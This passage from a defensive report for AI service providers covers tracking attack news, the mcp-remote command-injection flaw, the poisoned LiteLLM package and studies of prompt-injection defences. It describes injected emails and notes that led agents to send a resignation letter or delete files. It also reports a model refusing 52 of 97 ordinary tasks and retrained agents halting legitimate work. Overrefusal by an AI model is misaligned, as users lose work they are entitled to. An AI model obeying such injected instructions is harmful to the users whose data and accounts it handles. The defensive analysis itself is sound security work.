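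The labels show who reported something and where they saw it, but they don't guarantee that the report is true. For example, Sysdig, a security company, reported a ransomware attack run entirely by an AI. The report is labelled "real use", but Sysdig inferred the AI's role from the attacker's behaviour, such as a precise correction 31 seconds after a failed login. IPA points out that this is an inference. It also says it used AI to help write its summaries and does not vouch for the accuracy of the reports. A provider should therefore read the original report before spending money on a response.

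The bulletin is too slow to warn providers of new attacks in time. IPA published the August issue on 7 September, and it covers news from 8 June to 10 August, so its items were between 4 and 13 weeks old. The same issue quotes the security company CrowdStrike on flaws for which someone had published a demonstration attack. Of the cases of exploitation CrowdStrike observed in the first half of 2026, 88 per cent came within 48 hours of publication. Many flaws are never exploited, so not every new one is an emergency. But a provider that runs software open to the internet also needs a daily source. It can then use the bulletin to find what it missed and to see how separate reports fit together.

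### Why official guidance left out agents

Official guidance is slower still, because its writers want to settle their recommendations before publishing them. The MCP standard appeared in November 2024, but OWASP did not publish a list of the ten main risks for agents until December 2025. When the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications issued its technical guideline on 27 March 2026 (*Results of the public comment solicitation*, 2026), it still considered agents too unsettled to cover.

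Several of the 14 organisations that commented on the draft had asked for more. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, called for regular revisions and an early response to new technology in its *Submission of Comments on the MIC's Draft "Guidelines on Technical Measures"* (2026). In its full comment, which the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) published with its replies, the group complained that the draft seemed to put off dealing with such technology, although companies were already considering the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for agents. Palo Alto Networks argued that businesses were already using agents and that the danger had moved from single inputs and outputs to what an agent does over time. It wanted the next edition to cover agents.

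Fujitsu, like Cisco, thought the guideline's "orchestrator" already overlapped with agents. The ministry told Fujitsu that an orchestrator follows a predefined plan, while an agent makes its own decisions in pursuit of a goal. A provider may find this distinction hard to apply to a chatbot that chooses which of five tools to call.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) had a reasonable case for waiting. Companies may build a government's advice into contracts and purchasing rules, where a mistake can remain after the technology it concerned is no longer used. It also promised to follow new threats and supplement the guideline where necessary. But a company about to release an agent in April 2026 needed guidance sooner. A footnote in the panel's report directed readers to OWASP's threat model for agents, which covers manipulated goals, misused tools, corrupted memory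 and confusion between several agents, but the main text of the final guideline has no such footnote.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners issued guidance on agents on 1 May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *CISA and International Partners Release Guidance on Secure Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), a vendor's digest. That was five weeks after the ministry's guideline. A provider that reads only its own government's advice may therefore miss guidance available elsewhere. If official guidance omits a topic, the provider should check other sources rather than assume the topic is safe.

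### How to handle a security advisory

A provider needs a fixed procedure for handling attack reports, or it will prioritize those with the most alarming headlines. It collects reports, discards duplicates, checks whether it uses the affected component, judges the evidence, and tries the attack on a test copy. It then decides what to do, adds a test to stop the flaw from returning, and sets a deadline. CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in the program mcp-remote, illustrates each step.

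Some AI applications could originally connect only to MCP tools on the same computer. With mcp-remote, they can also use tools on other machines. When mcp-remote connects to a server that requires a login, it asks for the address of the login page and opens it in a browser. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), by the security company JFrog, explains that a hostile server could send a command disguised as an address. On Windows, mcp-remote passed the address to PowerShell, a program that runs commands, so the attacker's command ran without the attacker having to deceive a language model.

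Suppose the manufacturer's email agent uses mcp-remote version 0.1.14 on a Windows server to look up stock levels. The stock system is on the office network and uses an unencrypted connection. The travel company's public chatbot uses no MCP tools.

The CVE entry, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), appeared at 12:41 UTC on 9 July 2025. Within 24 minutes, CISA had added its assessment that the flaw had no known exploitation, was not easy to automate, and would give a successful attacker total control. GitHub (2025) published an advisory that afternoon and finished reviewing it that evening. The security vendor Snyk added *Command Injection Affecting mcp-remote package* (2025) to its database on 14 July. Both companies would have learned of the flaw by the next morning if they checked CVE entries or GitHub daily, but relying on Snyk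 alone would have delayed them by five days.

**Discarding duplicates.** The flaw has one number in the CVE catalogue and another at GitHub. The entry of the same title in OSV (2025), an open database of software flaws, lists the GitHub number as an alias, so a program can merge the two automatically. Spain's INCIBE-CERT repeated the same description and score. All of these entries go back to JFrog, which found the flaw, assigned its CVE number and scored its severity at 9.6, so they don't confirm one another. Someone who counted them separately would mistake one discovery for a wave of attacks.

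Duplicates can still contain different details. JFrog's short advisory, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), gives no mitigation except a link to the repaired code. JFrog's longer article gives two: installing version 0.1.16, or connecting only to trusted servers over HTTPS, which encrypts the connection. It is best to merge the entries under one heading and keep all the links.

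**Checking the inventory.** A component inventory lists the software, models and outside services that a system uses, with their versions and locations. The flaw affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, so the manufacturer is affected. It could easily have missed this, because the usual setup names mcp-remote only in the AI application's configuration file, with a command that fetches and starts it. A scanner that reads only a project's list of installed packages might not find it. Scanners that depend on the US National Vulnerability Database for extra details could also have trouble, because the flaw's status in that database is "Deferred", according to Arawa's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), a copy of several databases' records.

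JFrog showed that the attack gave full control of commands on Windows. On macOS and Linux, it could start programs but had less control over what they did. The attacker also needs a way in, such as running a server that the victim connects to. The manufacturer trusts its stock system, but JFrog describes another route that fits its case, in which someone already on the office network can intercept an unencrypted connection and send the false login address.

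At some point after publication, Snyk showed an EPSS score of 0.28 per cent for the flaw. EPSS estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days, which a severity score does not measure. The EPSS score applies to the flaw in general and does not account for the manufacturer's unencrypted connection, which puts the manufacturer at higher risk than a company using HTTPS.

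To reproduce the attack, an engineer at the manufacturer can build a test copy without real data or passwords and connect it to a fake server. JFrog's harmless demonstration opened the Windows calculator. If the calculator opens in the test, this setup is vulnerable, but if it doesn't, the engineer may have made a mistake. At first, JFrog could only start programs without giving them instructions, because the software changed spaces in the address into other characters. JFrog got full control after finding a kind of address that the software didn't change. When an update is quick and safe to install, it makes sense to install it before experimenting.

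The manufacturer can update mcp-remote, change how it is used, remove it or accept the risk. It should install version 0.1.16 and encrypt the connection, since each measure still helps if someone later undoes the other. It might also be able to do without mcp-remote, because by July 2025 several AI applications could connect directly to remote tools. However, JFrog expected that similar flaws might turn up in other MCP software.

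A regression test runs automatically after every change to check that an old fault has not returned. Here, a fake server sends the disguised command, and the test fails if any program starts. This would catch the fault if an engineer reinstalled an old version or if a replacement connector had the same mistake. The test should also check that a normal login still works. IPA reports that Off-by-1 Labs, part of the password company 1Password, studied 6,080 AI-written repairs for flaws that needed complex fixes. Only 26 per cent removed the flaw without changing how the program behaved, and 54 per cent left it in place or introduced a new one.

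Each deadline should have a named person as well as a date. In June 2026 CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to repair flaws in the highest risk category within three days and to check whether attackers had already got in. Flaws that pose little risk can wait for the next system upgrade. The order does not bind private companies, but they can copy the idea. The manufacturer could disconnect the stock system the same day, install the update within three days, and allow two weeks for the regression test.

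The travel company has much less to do. It finds no mcp-remote in the chatbot's inventory and records the date, the result and the reason. It should also ask whether its programmers use mcp-remote on their own computers, because an attacker who took over one might find the chatbot's passwords there. An engineer can spend a few minutes checking whether any of the company's own programs open addresses that an outside server sends. If none do, the company needs to do nothing more until it adds MCP tools. Building a test copy just because the flaw scored 9.6 would waste time.

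### Roles, time and help from suppliers

Someone has to collect and sort the reports, and someone who knows the system has to judge whether they apply to it. The people who test attacks need permission and a safe place to work. A manager with authority over the budget and the service should decide whether to switch off a feature or accept a risk. In a small company, one engineer may do everything except make that decision. An engineer who decides alone that a flaw can wait has accepted a risk on behalf of people who don't know about it. The engineer also needs a deputy, because new attacks can appear while the engineer is away.

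A company should make its inventory before it subscribes to more news, because the inventory largely determines how long monitoring takes. As an illustration, suppose a small provider receives 50 reports a week and needs two minutes to compare each with its inventory, or 100 minutes. If three reports apply and each takes half an hour to judge, that adds 90 minutes. One four-hour test a month adds about an hour a week, bringing the weekly total to a little over four hours. Without an inventory, the engineer might have to spend half an hour on every report, which would take 25 hours a week.

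Daily alerts, a weekly sorting session and a longer review every few months would suit many small providers. Some events should also trigger a review, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) suggests reassessing defences when the underlying model changes or learns from new data. The ministry sets no fixed interval because the right one depends on the system's purpose and the cost of the review.

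A small provider can leave much of the monitoring to its suppliers, especially for software that the suppliers run. In June 2026 the security company Varonis described SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Like EchoLeak, it sent stolen text out in the address of an image, with the help of one of Microsoft's own services, but the victim had to click a link first. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its side, and IPA notes that users didn't need to do anything. A company that only uses Copilot could limit its response to reading the notice and checking whether the flaw might have exposed its data before the fix.

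When a provider installs software itself, it also has to install the fixes. The maintainer of mcp-remote fixed the flaw promptly, but the fix helped only those who installed it. A small provider should turn on automatic alerts for its packages and decide in advance which updates it will install without further discussion.

The provider should also ask each supplier how it announces flaws, how soon, and to whom. As GhostApproval shows, these questions should cover weaknesses without CVE numbers too. It is also useful to ask whether the supplier gives notice before changing a model and whether it will list the outside components in its product. If a supplier answers none of these questions, the provider will have to do the monitoring itself, which may cost more than using a better supplier.

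Suppliers cannot monitor parts of a service they don't know about. Microsoft doesn't know which folders a customer has opened to an assistant by mistake, and a model developer doesn't know that a shop lets its chatbot pay refunds. Even the smallest provider therefore has to keep its own risk assessment up to date and work out for itself how a new attack would change it.

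## Whether monitoring attack trends makes a service safer

The advice to follow attack trends rests on a short argument:

1. New attacks on AI services keep appearing.
2. A provider can learn of a new attack before the attack hits its own service.
3. A provider that knows of an attack can reduce the risk from it.
4. Monitoring attack trends therefore reduces the risk to the service.

The record of new attack variants and newly attacked features since 2023 strongly supports the first premise. The second and third premises are true of only some attacks.

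The most direct test of the conclusion would be to compare break-ins at providers that follow attack trends with break-ins at similar providers that don't. None of the studies below does this, and it would be hard to do well because providers that follow trends tend to take other precautions too. The evidence therefore concerns the premises.

### A poisoned package with no warning

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets software use language models from many suppliers through one interface. Programmers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of Python software. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two versions containing code that steals passwords and keys. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and anything stored in environment variables, where AI applications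 often keep the keys to their model suppliers. It sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

Accounts of how the attack began differ. *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* (Shi's AI Notebook, 2026), a blog post and one of the weaker sources, says that attackers hijacked a maintainer's PyPI account. LiteLLM believes the attack started with Trivy, a security scanner that it ran automatically during its release process. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the attack to Trivy, and says the compromise exposed an API token, which lets a program publish new versions without a password. The accounts are compatible because anyone with such a token can publish in the maintainer's name.

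The sources also disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and its chief executive and chief technology officer later repeated that figure in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) says about three hours. PyPI, which blocked the package and keeps the download records, gives 2 hours 32 minutes. LiteLLM's figure is hard to believe, because 40 minutes from the first upload would end at 11:19 UTC, but Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) dates the discovery to 11:48.

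Download counts vary for a similar reason. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000, Shi's AI Notebook gives 46,996 in 46 minutes, and PyPI counted over 119,000 for the whole period. These figures don't show how many victims there were, because one company's automated systems may download the same package many times a day.

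The discovery depended on luck. Researchers at FutureSearch noticed the malware because a mistake in it made it copy itself until their machine crashed. Without that mistake, it might have stayed available for much longer. PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the package 1 hour 12 minutes later. In the meantime, according to Integrity360, the attackers flooded the public discussion of the problem with spam and used a maintainer's account to close it.

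Suppose the travel company's software fetches the newest version of LiteLLM every time an engineer rebuilds the chatbot. A rebuild at 10:50 UTC that morning would have installed the malware. No bulletin, CVE entry or sharing group could have prevented this, because only the attackers knew about the malware at that point. An engineer who reads security news once a day would have learned of the package after PyPI had removed it, so the second premise is false for this kind of attack.

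### Warnings about the method

The package gave no warning, but earlier attacks had used the same method. Datadog Security Labs traces the LiteLLM compromise to a campaign that had already reached Trivy, the JavaScript package collection npm and the security company Checkmarx. Three days after LiteLLM, the campaign reached telnyx, a Python package for telephone services, whose malicious versions were available for 3 hours 42 minutes. Someone who read about LiteLLM on 25 March could have stopped their systems from installing brand-new versions of any package, even without knowing that telnyx would be next.

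One of the two ways PyPI recommends to do this is to use a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package a program uses, along with a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The installer then rejects any other version or any altered file. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations had no fixed version and took the latest. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run copy did fix its versions, and LiteLLM says the customers who used it were unaffected.

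The second method is a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any version less than, say, three days old. Either method would have kept out both packages, and neither requires knowing which package attackers will choose.

A cooldown delays repairs as well as malware. When the flaw in mcp-remote became public in July 2025, a repaired version was available and CISA knew of no exploitation. As in the second premise, the manufacturer had a chance to install the repair before anyone attacked. Waiting three days could have wasted that chance, since most of the exploitation CrowdStrike saw after a public demonstration came within 48 hours. PyPI therefore advises companies to combine a cooldown with scanning for known flaws, and notes that two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security repairs.

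Cooldowns also work only if somebody examines new versions during the wait. PyPI works with researchers who regularly scan uploads, but a crash on a user's machine exposed the malware in LiteLLM. If every company waited three days, some malware would probably take longer to find.

Even a late warning can reduce the harm, because a stolen key stops working once its owner cancels it. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the two versions to replace every credential on the affected machine. Datadog gave similar advice and added that companies should check whether the attackers had left a way back in. If the travel company had read this on 25 March, it might have cancelled the key to its model supplier's service before a thief ran up a large bill, but it would have needed a record of which versions it had installed and when.

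How much notice a provider gets depends on the kind of attack. Indirect prompt injection was publicly known for nearly three and a half years before Proofpoint described criminals selling tools for it. A provider may have days or only hours of notice for a published software flaw. It may get no notice of a poisoned package, except from earlier attacks that used the same method.

### Defences built from known attacks

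Early notice is useful only if the provider can act on it. An obvious response to prompt injection is to collect examples and train a model or filter to recognise them.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The designers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against fixed lists of old attacks, or against automated attacks that were weak or not tailored to the defence.

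Three of the defences change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any outside text. Three retrain the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters, mostly trained on a mixture of known attacks and harmless text. The other two rely on a secret. One, Data Sentinel, tells a model to repeat a hidden word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails to repeat it.

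The researchers attacked each defence repeatedly, scoring their attempts and revising the most promising ones. In some tests, they calculated the revisions from the model's parameters. In others, they trained a language model to attack by rewarding its successes, or had a language model rewrite the best attempts. They also held an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

Most of the defences failed on over 90 per cent of the tests. MetaSecAlign, a model retrained to resist injection, had let through 2 per cent of ready-made attacks, but the automated search succeeded against it 96 per cent of the time. For two of the prompt-based defences, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1 per cent to over 95 per cent. Three of the four filters failed more than 90 per cent of the time, and the other failed 71 per cent of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search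 succeeded in 69 per cent, while at least one human participant succeeded in every scenario.

One successful injection shows why the filters did so badly. It was a note saying that a new company policy required staff to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a particular file. Like the EchoLeak email, it reads as ordinary office writing, so a filter strict enough to block it would also block many genuine notes.

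The study is strong evidence that training on old attacks does not stop a determined attacker, but weaker evidence about the average attacker. The researchers assumed plentiful computing power, and their search against the filters had access to the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a real service would normally hide. They wanted to know whether an attacker could beat each defence, not how many resources that would take. They also accept that filters block some unsophisticated attacks. This is useful to a provider, because some of the injections researchers have found on the public web are copies of the same template.

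### Many examples of one trick

A November 2026 study suggests that the number of known attacks a provider collects for training can be a misleading guide to the protection they give. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the two automated attack tools described earlier, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which tended to repeat one trick in different words. They ran the tools on 560 practice tasks and retrained two small language models on the attacks that worked.

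PISmith looked like the better tool. It succeeded on 69 per cent of the practice tasks against one of the models, Qwen3-4B, compared with 33 per cent for RL-Hammer. The researchers then tested the retrained agents on 40 new tasks, using three kinds of attack that had not been used in training. Two of these could revise an injection about 250 times.

The researchers retrained each model in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. In imitation training, it learned to copy the actions it had taken when there was no injection. The table shows on how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks worked. The last column is for attacks from PIPETTE, the researchers' own tool.

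| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer against both models, but the agent retrained on PISmith's attacks was the weaker one in three of the four comparisons. Help Net Security summarised this by saying that agents retrained on a bigger pile of attacks "came out easier to hijack". This is true only in comparison with agents retrained on the smaller collection. The experiment does not show that retraining made an agent weaker than no retraining.

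The evidence is also weaker than "three of four" suggests, because two of the three differences are only one or two tasks. The gap between 11 and 19 is the only large one, and it could be partly chance with just 40 tasks. Those tasks were known weak spots, so the rates for ordinary tasks would probably be lower.

The results for PIPETTE, the researchers' tool, make their explanation more convincing. PIPETTE uses a language model to describe how each successful attack misleads the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. It collects these tricks and gives the attacking model an extra reward for successful attacks that the known tricks do not explain. PIPETTE collected the most attacks of the three for both models, including 8,299 against Qwen3-4B, yet it produced the strongest agent in every row. A large collection is therefore not harmful in itself. The likely problem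 is repetition, although He and colleagues do not claim to have proved that it is the only cause.

Retraining can also make a service less useful. Llama-8B's completion rate on tasks that contained no attack fell from 40 per cent to 15 per cent after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks. A likely reason is that the agent had learned to stop whenever a document contained anything resembling an instruction. The full method, which also teaches the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, avoided this loss.

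The agents trained with the full method may do worse against stronger attackers. He and colleagues also tested MetaSecAlign with an automated search, which succeeded on only 12.5 per cent of tasks. The same kind of search had beaten MetaSecAlign 96 per cent of the time for Nasr and colleagues. The two teams used different tests, and He and colleagues ran their search with a small model, which succeeded on just 17.5 per cent of tasks even against the unprotected Llama-8B. They acknowledge that an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

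### Evidence that a quick response helps

The best experimental support for the third premise comes from an older jailbreak study by Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024). *Rapid Response* tested how well a developer could block a new jailbreak method after seeing only a few examples. They used six methods and three models of that time, including GPT-4o. For each method, they gave a language model the observed examples and had it write 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then used the imitations to build five kinds of defence.

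The best defence was a retrained filter. Given one example of each attack method, it cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 240-fold and that of variants it had not seen more than 15-fold. For one such variant, the filter learned from requests written in a simple letter-substitution code and was tested on requests in Morse code. Without the imitations, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 1.3 per cent with the full set. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

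Peng and colleagues also tried lists of text patterns, which a language model wrote and refined from the same examples. After one example, the lists cut the success of similar attacks more than 15-fold. They did noticeably worse against the unseen variants, because a pattern matches particular wording and a variant may use none of it.

Peng and colleagues tested different attackers from Nasr and colleagues, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Peng's team prepared its attack variants in advance, so nobody revised an attack after seeing how the new filter responded. The team says that attackers who know about the method might find ways around it. Its results are good evidence of how the filter handles people who copy a published attack or change it a little, but weak evidence of how it handles people who study the defence.

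How much a quick response reduces the risk therefore depends on who is attacking. Suppose 100 people a month copy a published jailbreak and half of them succeed, while two skilled attackers adapt it and always succeed. A filter that cuts the success rate of the copied attacks by a factor of 15 reduces the number of successful attacks from 52 a month to about 5. But if only the two skilled attackers want the manufacturer's contracts, the expected loss may hardly change.

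Peng and colleagues consider rapid response most suitable when the developer can spot new attacks quickly and a single successful attack does little harm. An assistant that occasionally writes a rude poem does little harm, but one successful attack on an email agent that can send out confidential designs may do all the damage before anyone has an example to learn from.

OpenAI uses a similar cycle for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in AI agent, but tries to find the attacks first. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to attack the agent. The attacking model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model can revise the injection several times before producing a final version.

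In one attack that OpenAI found this way, a malicious email contained instructions to resign on the user's behalf. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent a resignation letter to the chief executive instead. By December 2025 OpenAI had retrained the agent against a newly discovered class of attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the new version to all Atlas users. The company says it can also use real attackers' methods in the same cycle.

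Training against an attacker that keeps changing avoids one weakness of a fixed list of attacks, and OpenAI can see its agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot. But OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the retraining, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped. The robustness figures it published for GPT-6 Sol in October 2026 do not separate the effect of this cycle from that of other improvements. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

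The Atlas programme is also better evidence for testing than for reading about other people's attacks. OpenAI says its attacking model found strategies that appeared in neither its human red-teaming campaign nor outside reports. A shop that uses a supplier's model cannot run such a programme itself, but it may benefit when the supplier runs one.

### Which uses of attack news have good support

Monitoring attack trends reduces risk when the provider responds with a change that still works after attackers reword or adapt the attack.

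Installing repairs has the clearest support. Once the manufacturer has replaced the faulty version of mcp-remote, the disguised command no longer runs, however the attacker writes it. The benefit depends on installing the repair before somebody uses the flaw, so fast news is most useful here. This support comes from how repairs work, since none of the sources here measures how many break-ins are prevented by installing repairs promptly.

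Reducing a service's exposure is similarly well supported, and can help even against attacks that nobody has reported yet. A provider that pinned its package versions after reading about LiteLLM was also protected from the telnyx attack. A provider that reads about malicious calendar invitations can make its assistant ignore invitations from strangers, which stops reworded versions of the attack as well as the published one.

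Attack news is also a good source of tests, as long as testers treat each report as a starting point. Nasr and colleagues showed that a defence can pass a fixed list of old attacks and then fail almost completely when the attacker revises those attacks. The results from He and colleagues suggest that testers should count the different tricks used in attacks rather than the individual examples.

Moderate evidence supports retraining a filter on newly reported attacks. Retraining can stop most people who copy an attack, at least for a while, but a provider should not rely on it where one successful attack would do great damage.

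The evidence is weakest for lists of known malicious phrases. The pattern lists in the 2024 experiments became much less effective when the wording changed, and the meeting note that led to a file being deleted contained no suspicious phrase. Phrase lists also block harmless text, like the tutorials Khodayari and colleagues found in their search of the web.

A list works much better when the attacker cannot change the items on it. LiteLLM's notice listed two package versions and a file that one of them leaves behind, so a company could search its machines for them. An injection has no such fixed form. A phrase list may still be worth keeping to stop pranks and copied templates, since it takes little effort, but the manufacturer should not lower its likelihood rating for the email agent because of it.

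## Limiting the damage from attacks that were not foreseen

Some security measures, such as filtering out hostile prompts or training a model to refuse them, depend on recognising an attack. Others limit what an attacker can achieve even if nobody notices the attack. For example, if the shop's refund tool rejects every payment above £50, the cap works against new tricks as well as known ones.

Limits on what a system can do matter more when an attack is new. A filter's success depends on how closely the attack resembles the examples used to build it, and most filters failed against attackers who adapted to them. A provider can't know how often its filter will miss an attack that nobody has described yet, but it can list everything its system can read, send, change or spend. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* and does harm *H*, the expected loss is *pH*, so cutting *H* to a twentieth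 cuts the expected loss to a twentieth, whatever *p* is. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, a rate he considers "very much a failing grade" in web security.

Engineers can also make mistakes when setting limits, as EchoLeak's route through a permitted domain showed. But closing that gap stops every attack that relies on it, however the attack is worded. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that strong confidence in restrictions on an agent's actions is premature, because designers have mostly tested them against fixed attacks.

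### What developers and providers can each do

Japan's communications ministry, 総務省, sorts the main defences in its March 2026 guideline by who can apply them and which attacks they help against.

| Measure | Who takes it | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Denial of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist malicious instructions | Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restrictions in the system prompt | Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
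| Checking users' prompts | Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checking retrieved content | Provider | | Yes | |
| Checking outputs | Provider | Yes | Yes | |
| Restricting access rights | Provider | Yes | Yes | |

A measure may still help against an attack when the table cell for that pair is empty. For example, the ministry's annex recommends limiting output length to reduce denial of service, although the table has no mark there.

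A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests and to follow the system prompt over anything in a customer's message or a retrieved document. This stops many crude attacks in every service that uses the model. It misses some of the more sophisticated ones, and the ministry warns that attackers will word their requests more skilfully than ordinary users do.

A cautious model may also refuse harmless work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 ordinary tasks, such as handling email and booking travel, with no attack present. The tasks came from a well-known test of prompt injection, and the researchers suspect the model associated the setting with attacks. Refusals may be rarer in real services, but a provider should check this before choosing a model.

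The provider can use the system prompt to tell the model its role, what it must refuse and how to respond when someone tries to change the rules. For an assistant that queries a database, the ministry suggests instructions such as using only certain tables and never altering data. Such instructions are easy to write and deter casual misuse, but a clever prompt injection may override them, so the provider should also enforce the same restrictions in the database itself.

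The ministry (総務省) also advises providers to keep passwords, API keys and database table names out of the system prompt, since visitors may extract it. In the annex, it prefers a key management system, a separate service that stores secrets, to environment variables, which an intruder in the AI system could read. The malware in LiteLLM searched environment variables for secrets.

A service can check prompts and retrieved content with a blocklist, which rejects text containing phrases such as "drop table", a command that deletes part of a database. A blocklist is fast but misses unfamiliar attacks. A second language model can judge wording that isn't on any list, though it makes mistakes and may slow the service down. The ministry recommends using both.

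For retrieved content, the software can also put tags around outside text and label how trustworthy its source is. But the model processes these tags as tokens, like the rest of its input, so they may not stop an attack. A check for hidden instructions would also miss a false returns policy, because it contains none. The provider could accept only sources it trusts, but the travel company's chatbot would then have little information about small guesthouses.

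Filters that stop the same number of attacks can differ greatly in how much useful work they block. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), injections succeeded in 17.5 per cent of new test cases against an unprotected agent and in 7.5 per cent with either of two filters. The agent completed 90 per cent of its tasks with one filter and only 40 per cent with the other. The percentages are consistent with 40 cases, which would mean seven successful attacks without a filter and three with either one. None of the attacks in an older set had worked, even without a filter, so a provider could not have used that set to choose between the two filters.

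Limits on length work even when nobody recognises an attack. A cap on input or output length restricts how much computing one request can use. The provider can also limit the number of turns in a conversation, which hinders attackers who approach a forbidden answer gradually. These limits inconvenience customers with long or complicated questions.

**Checks on outputs.** Software can search an answer for information that should never leave the service, such as passwords or other people's addresses. It may miss a secret that the model has paraphrased or encoded, and it may stop a shop's assistant from telling a customer their own address. If the output is a request to a tool, ordinary code can check that each value has the right type and lies within a permitted range, such as a £50 cap on refunds.

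The ministry's guideline separately covers attacks that need more preparation. It recommends checking where data and models come from to guard against data poisoning and tampered models. Providers can guard against model extraction by restricting the number of requests and by hiding or rounding the word probabilities that some models return with their answers. Rounding makes the probabilities less useful to customers who use them to spot unreliable answers.

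### Giving the system fewer rights

Under the principle of least privilege, a system has only the access rights its task needs. The ministry gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to delete every file on a server. The model writes the command, and the orchestrator passes it to the operating system. If the orchestrator runs with administrator rights, the operating system deletes the files. Otherwise it refuses, no matter how persuasive the prompt was.

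Databases offer finer control, because the shop can let its assistant read orders but not change them, and can restrict each session to the rows belonging to the logged-in customer. In a document search, the software can attach a label such as "personnel department only" to each chunk and pass the model only the chunks that the current user is allowed to read. The provider should also restrict who can add documents, which makes knowledge poisoning harder.

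Least privilege doesn't prevent misuse of the rights an assistant still has. A shop's assistant that needs to pay refunds can still pay the wrong person. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take there. The shop could reduce this problem by limiting refunds to one order and one payment card for the length of a conversation.

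It takes staff time to define narrow rights and handle exceptions. Narrow rights also remove useful functions. For example, an assistant that can read only one customer's orders can't detect that fifty customers received the same faulty kettle.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

When a provider decides which rights to combine, it can check whether they create what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Willison reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all the leaks of this kind that researchers had demonstrated in their products, usually by blocking the way out rather than by training the model to recognise injected instructions.

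A company that assembles its own agent can't rely on a vendor to limit the damage from an attack. One connector may supply private data, another hostile text and a third a way to send the data out, though each looks harmless alone. A connector for GitHub combined all three. It could open private code, read public bug reports that anyone can write, and publish proposed changes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

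- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an AI agent to do no more than two of three things in a session: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs to do all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

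Meta applies the rule to an email assistant in three ways. If the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, a stranger's injection never reaches it. If it has no private data, there is nothing for an injection to steal. If it can send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, it can't send the data to the attacker. The third design is the most practical for the manufacturer, because a sales office has to read mail from strangers and look up information for customers.

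The properties can also change during a session. Meta suggests that an agent could first search the web without access to internal systems, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens those systems. It may still carry an injection from the web, but it can no longer send anything out.

Fogel's objection to the trifecta, that some attacks need only two of the properties, also applies partly to Meta's rule. Meta's wider definitions cover the refund fraudster's attack, because the refund tool is a sensitive system and using it changes something, but other attacks are still possible. An agent with A and C could post false reviews in the company's name, even if it holds no private data. An agent with A and B could summarise a forged invoice and lead an employee to pay the wrong account. An agent with B and C relies on somebody's judgement of which senders are trustworthy,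 and a criminal may have taken over a trusted sender's mailbox.

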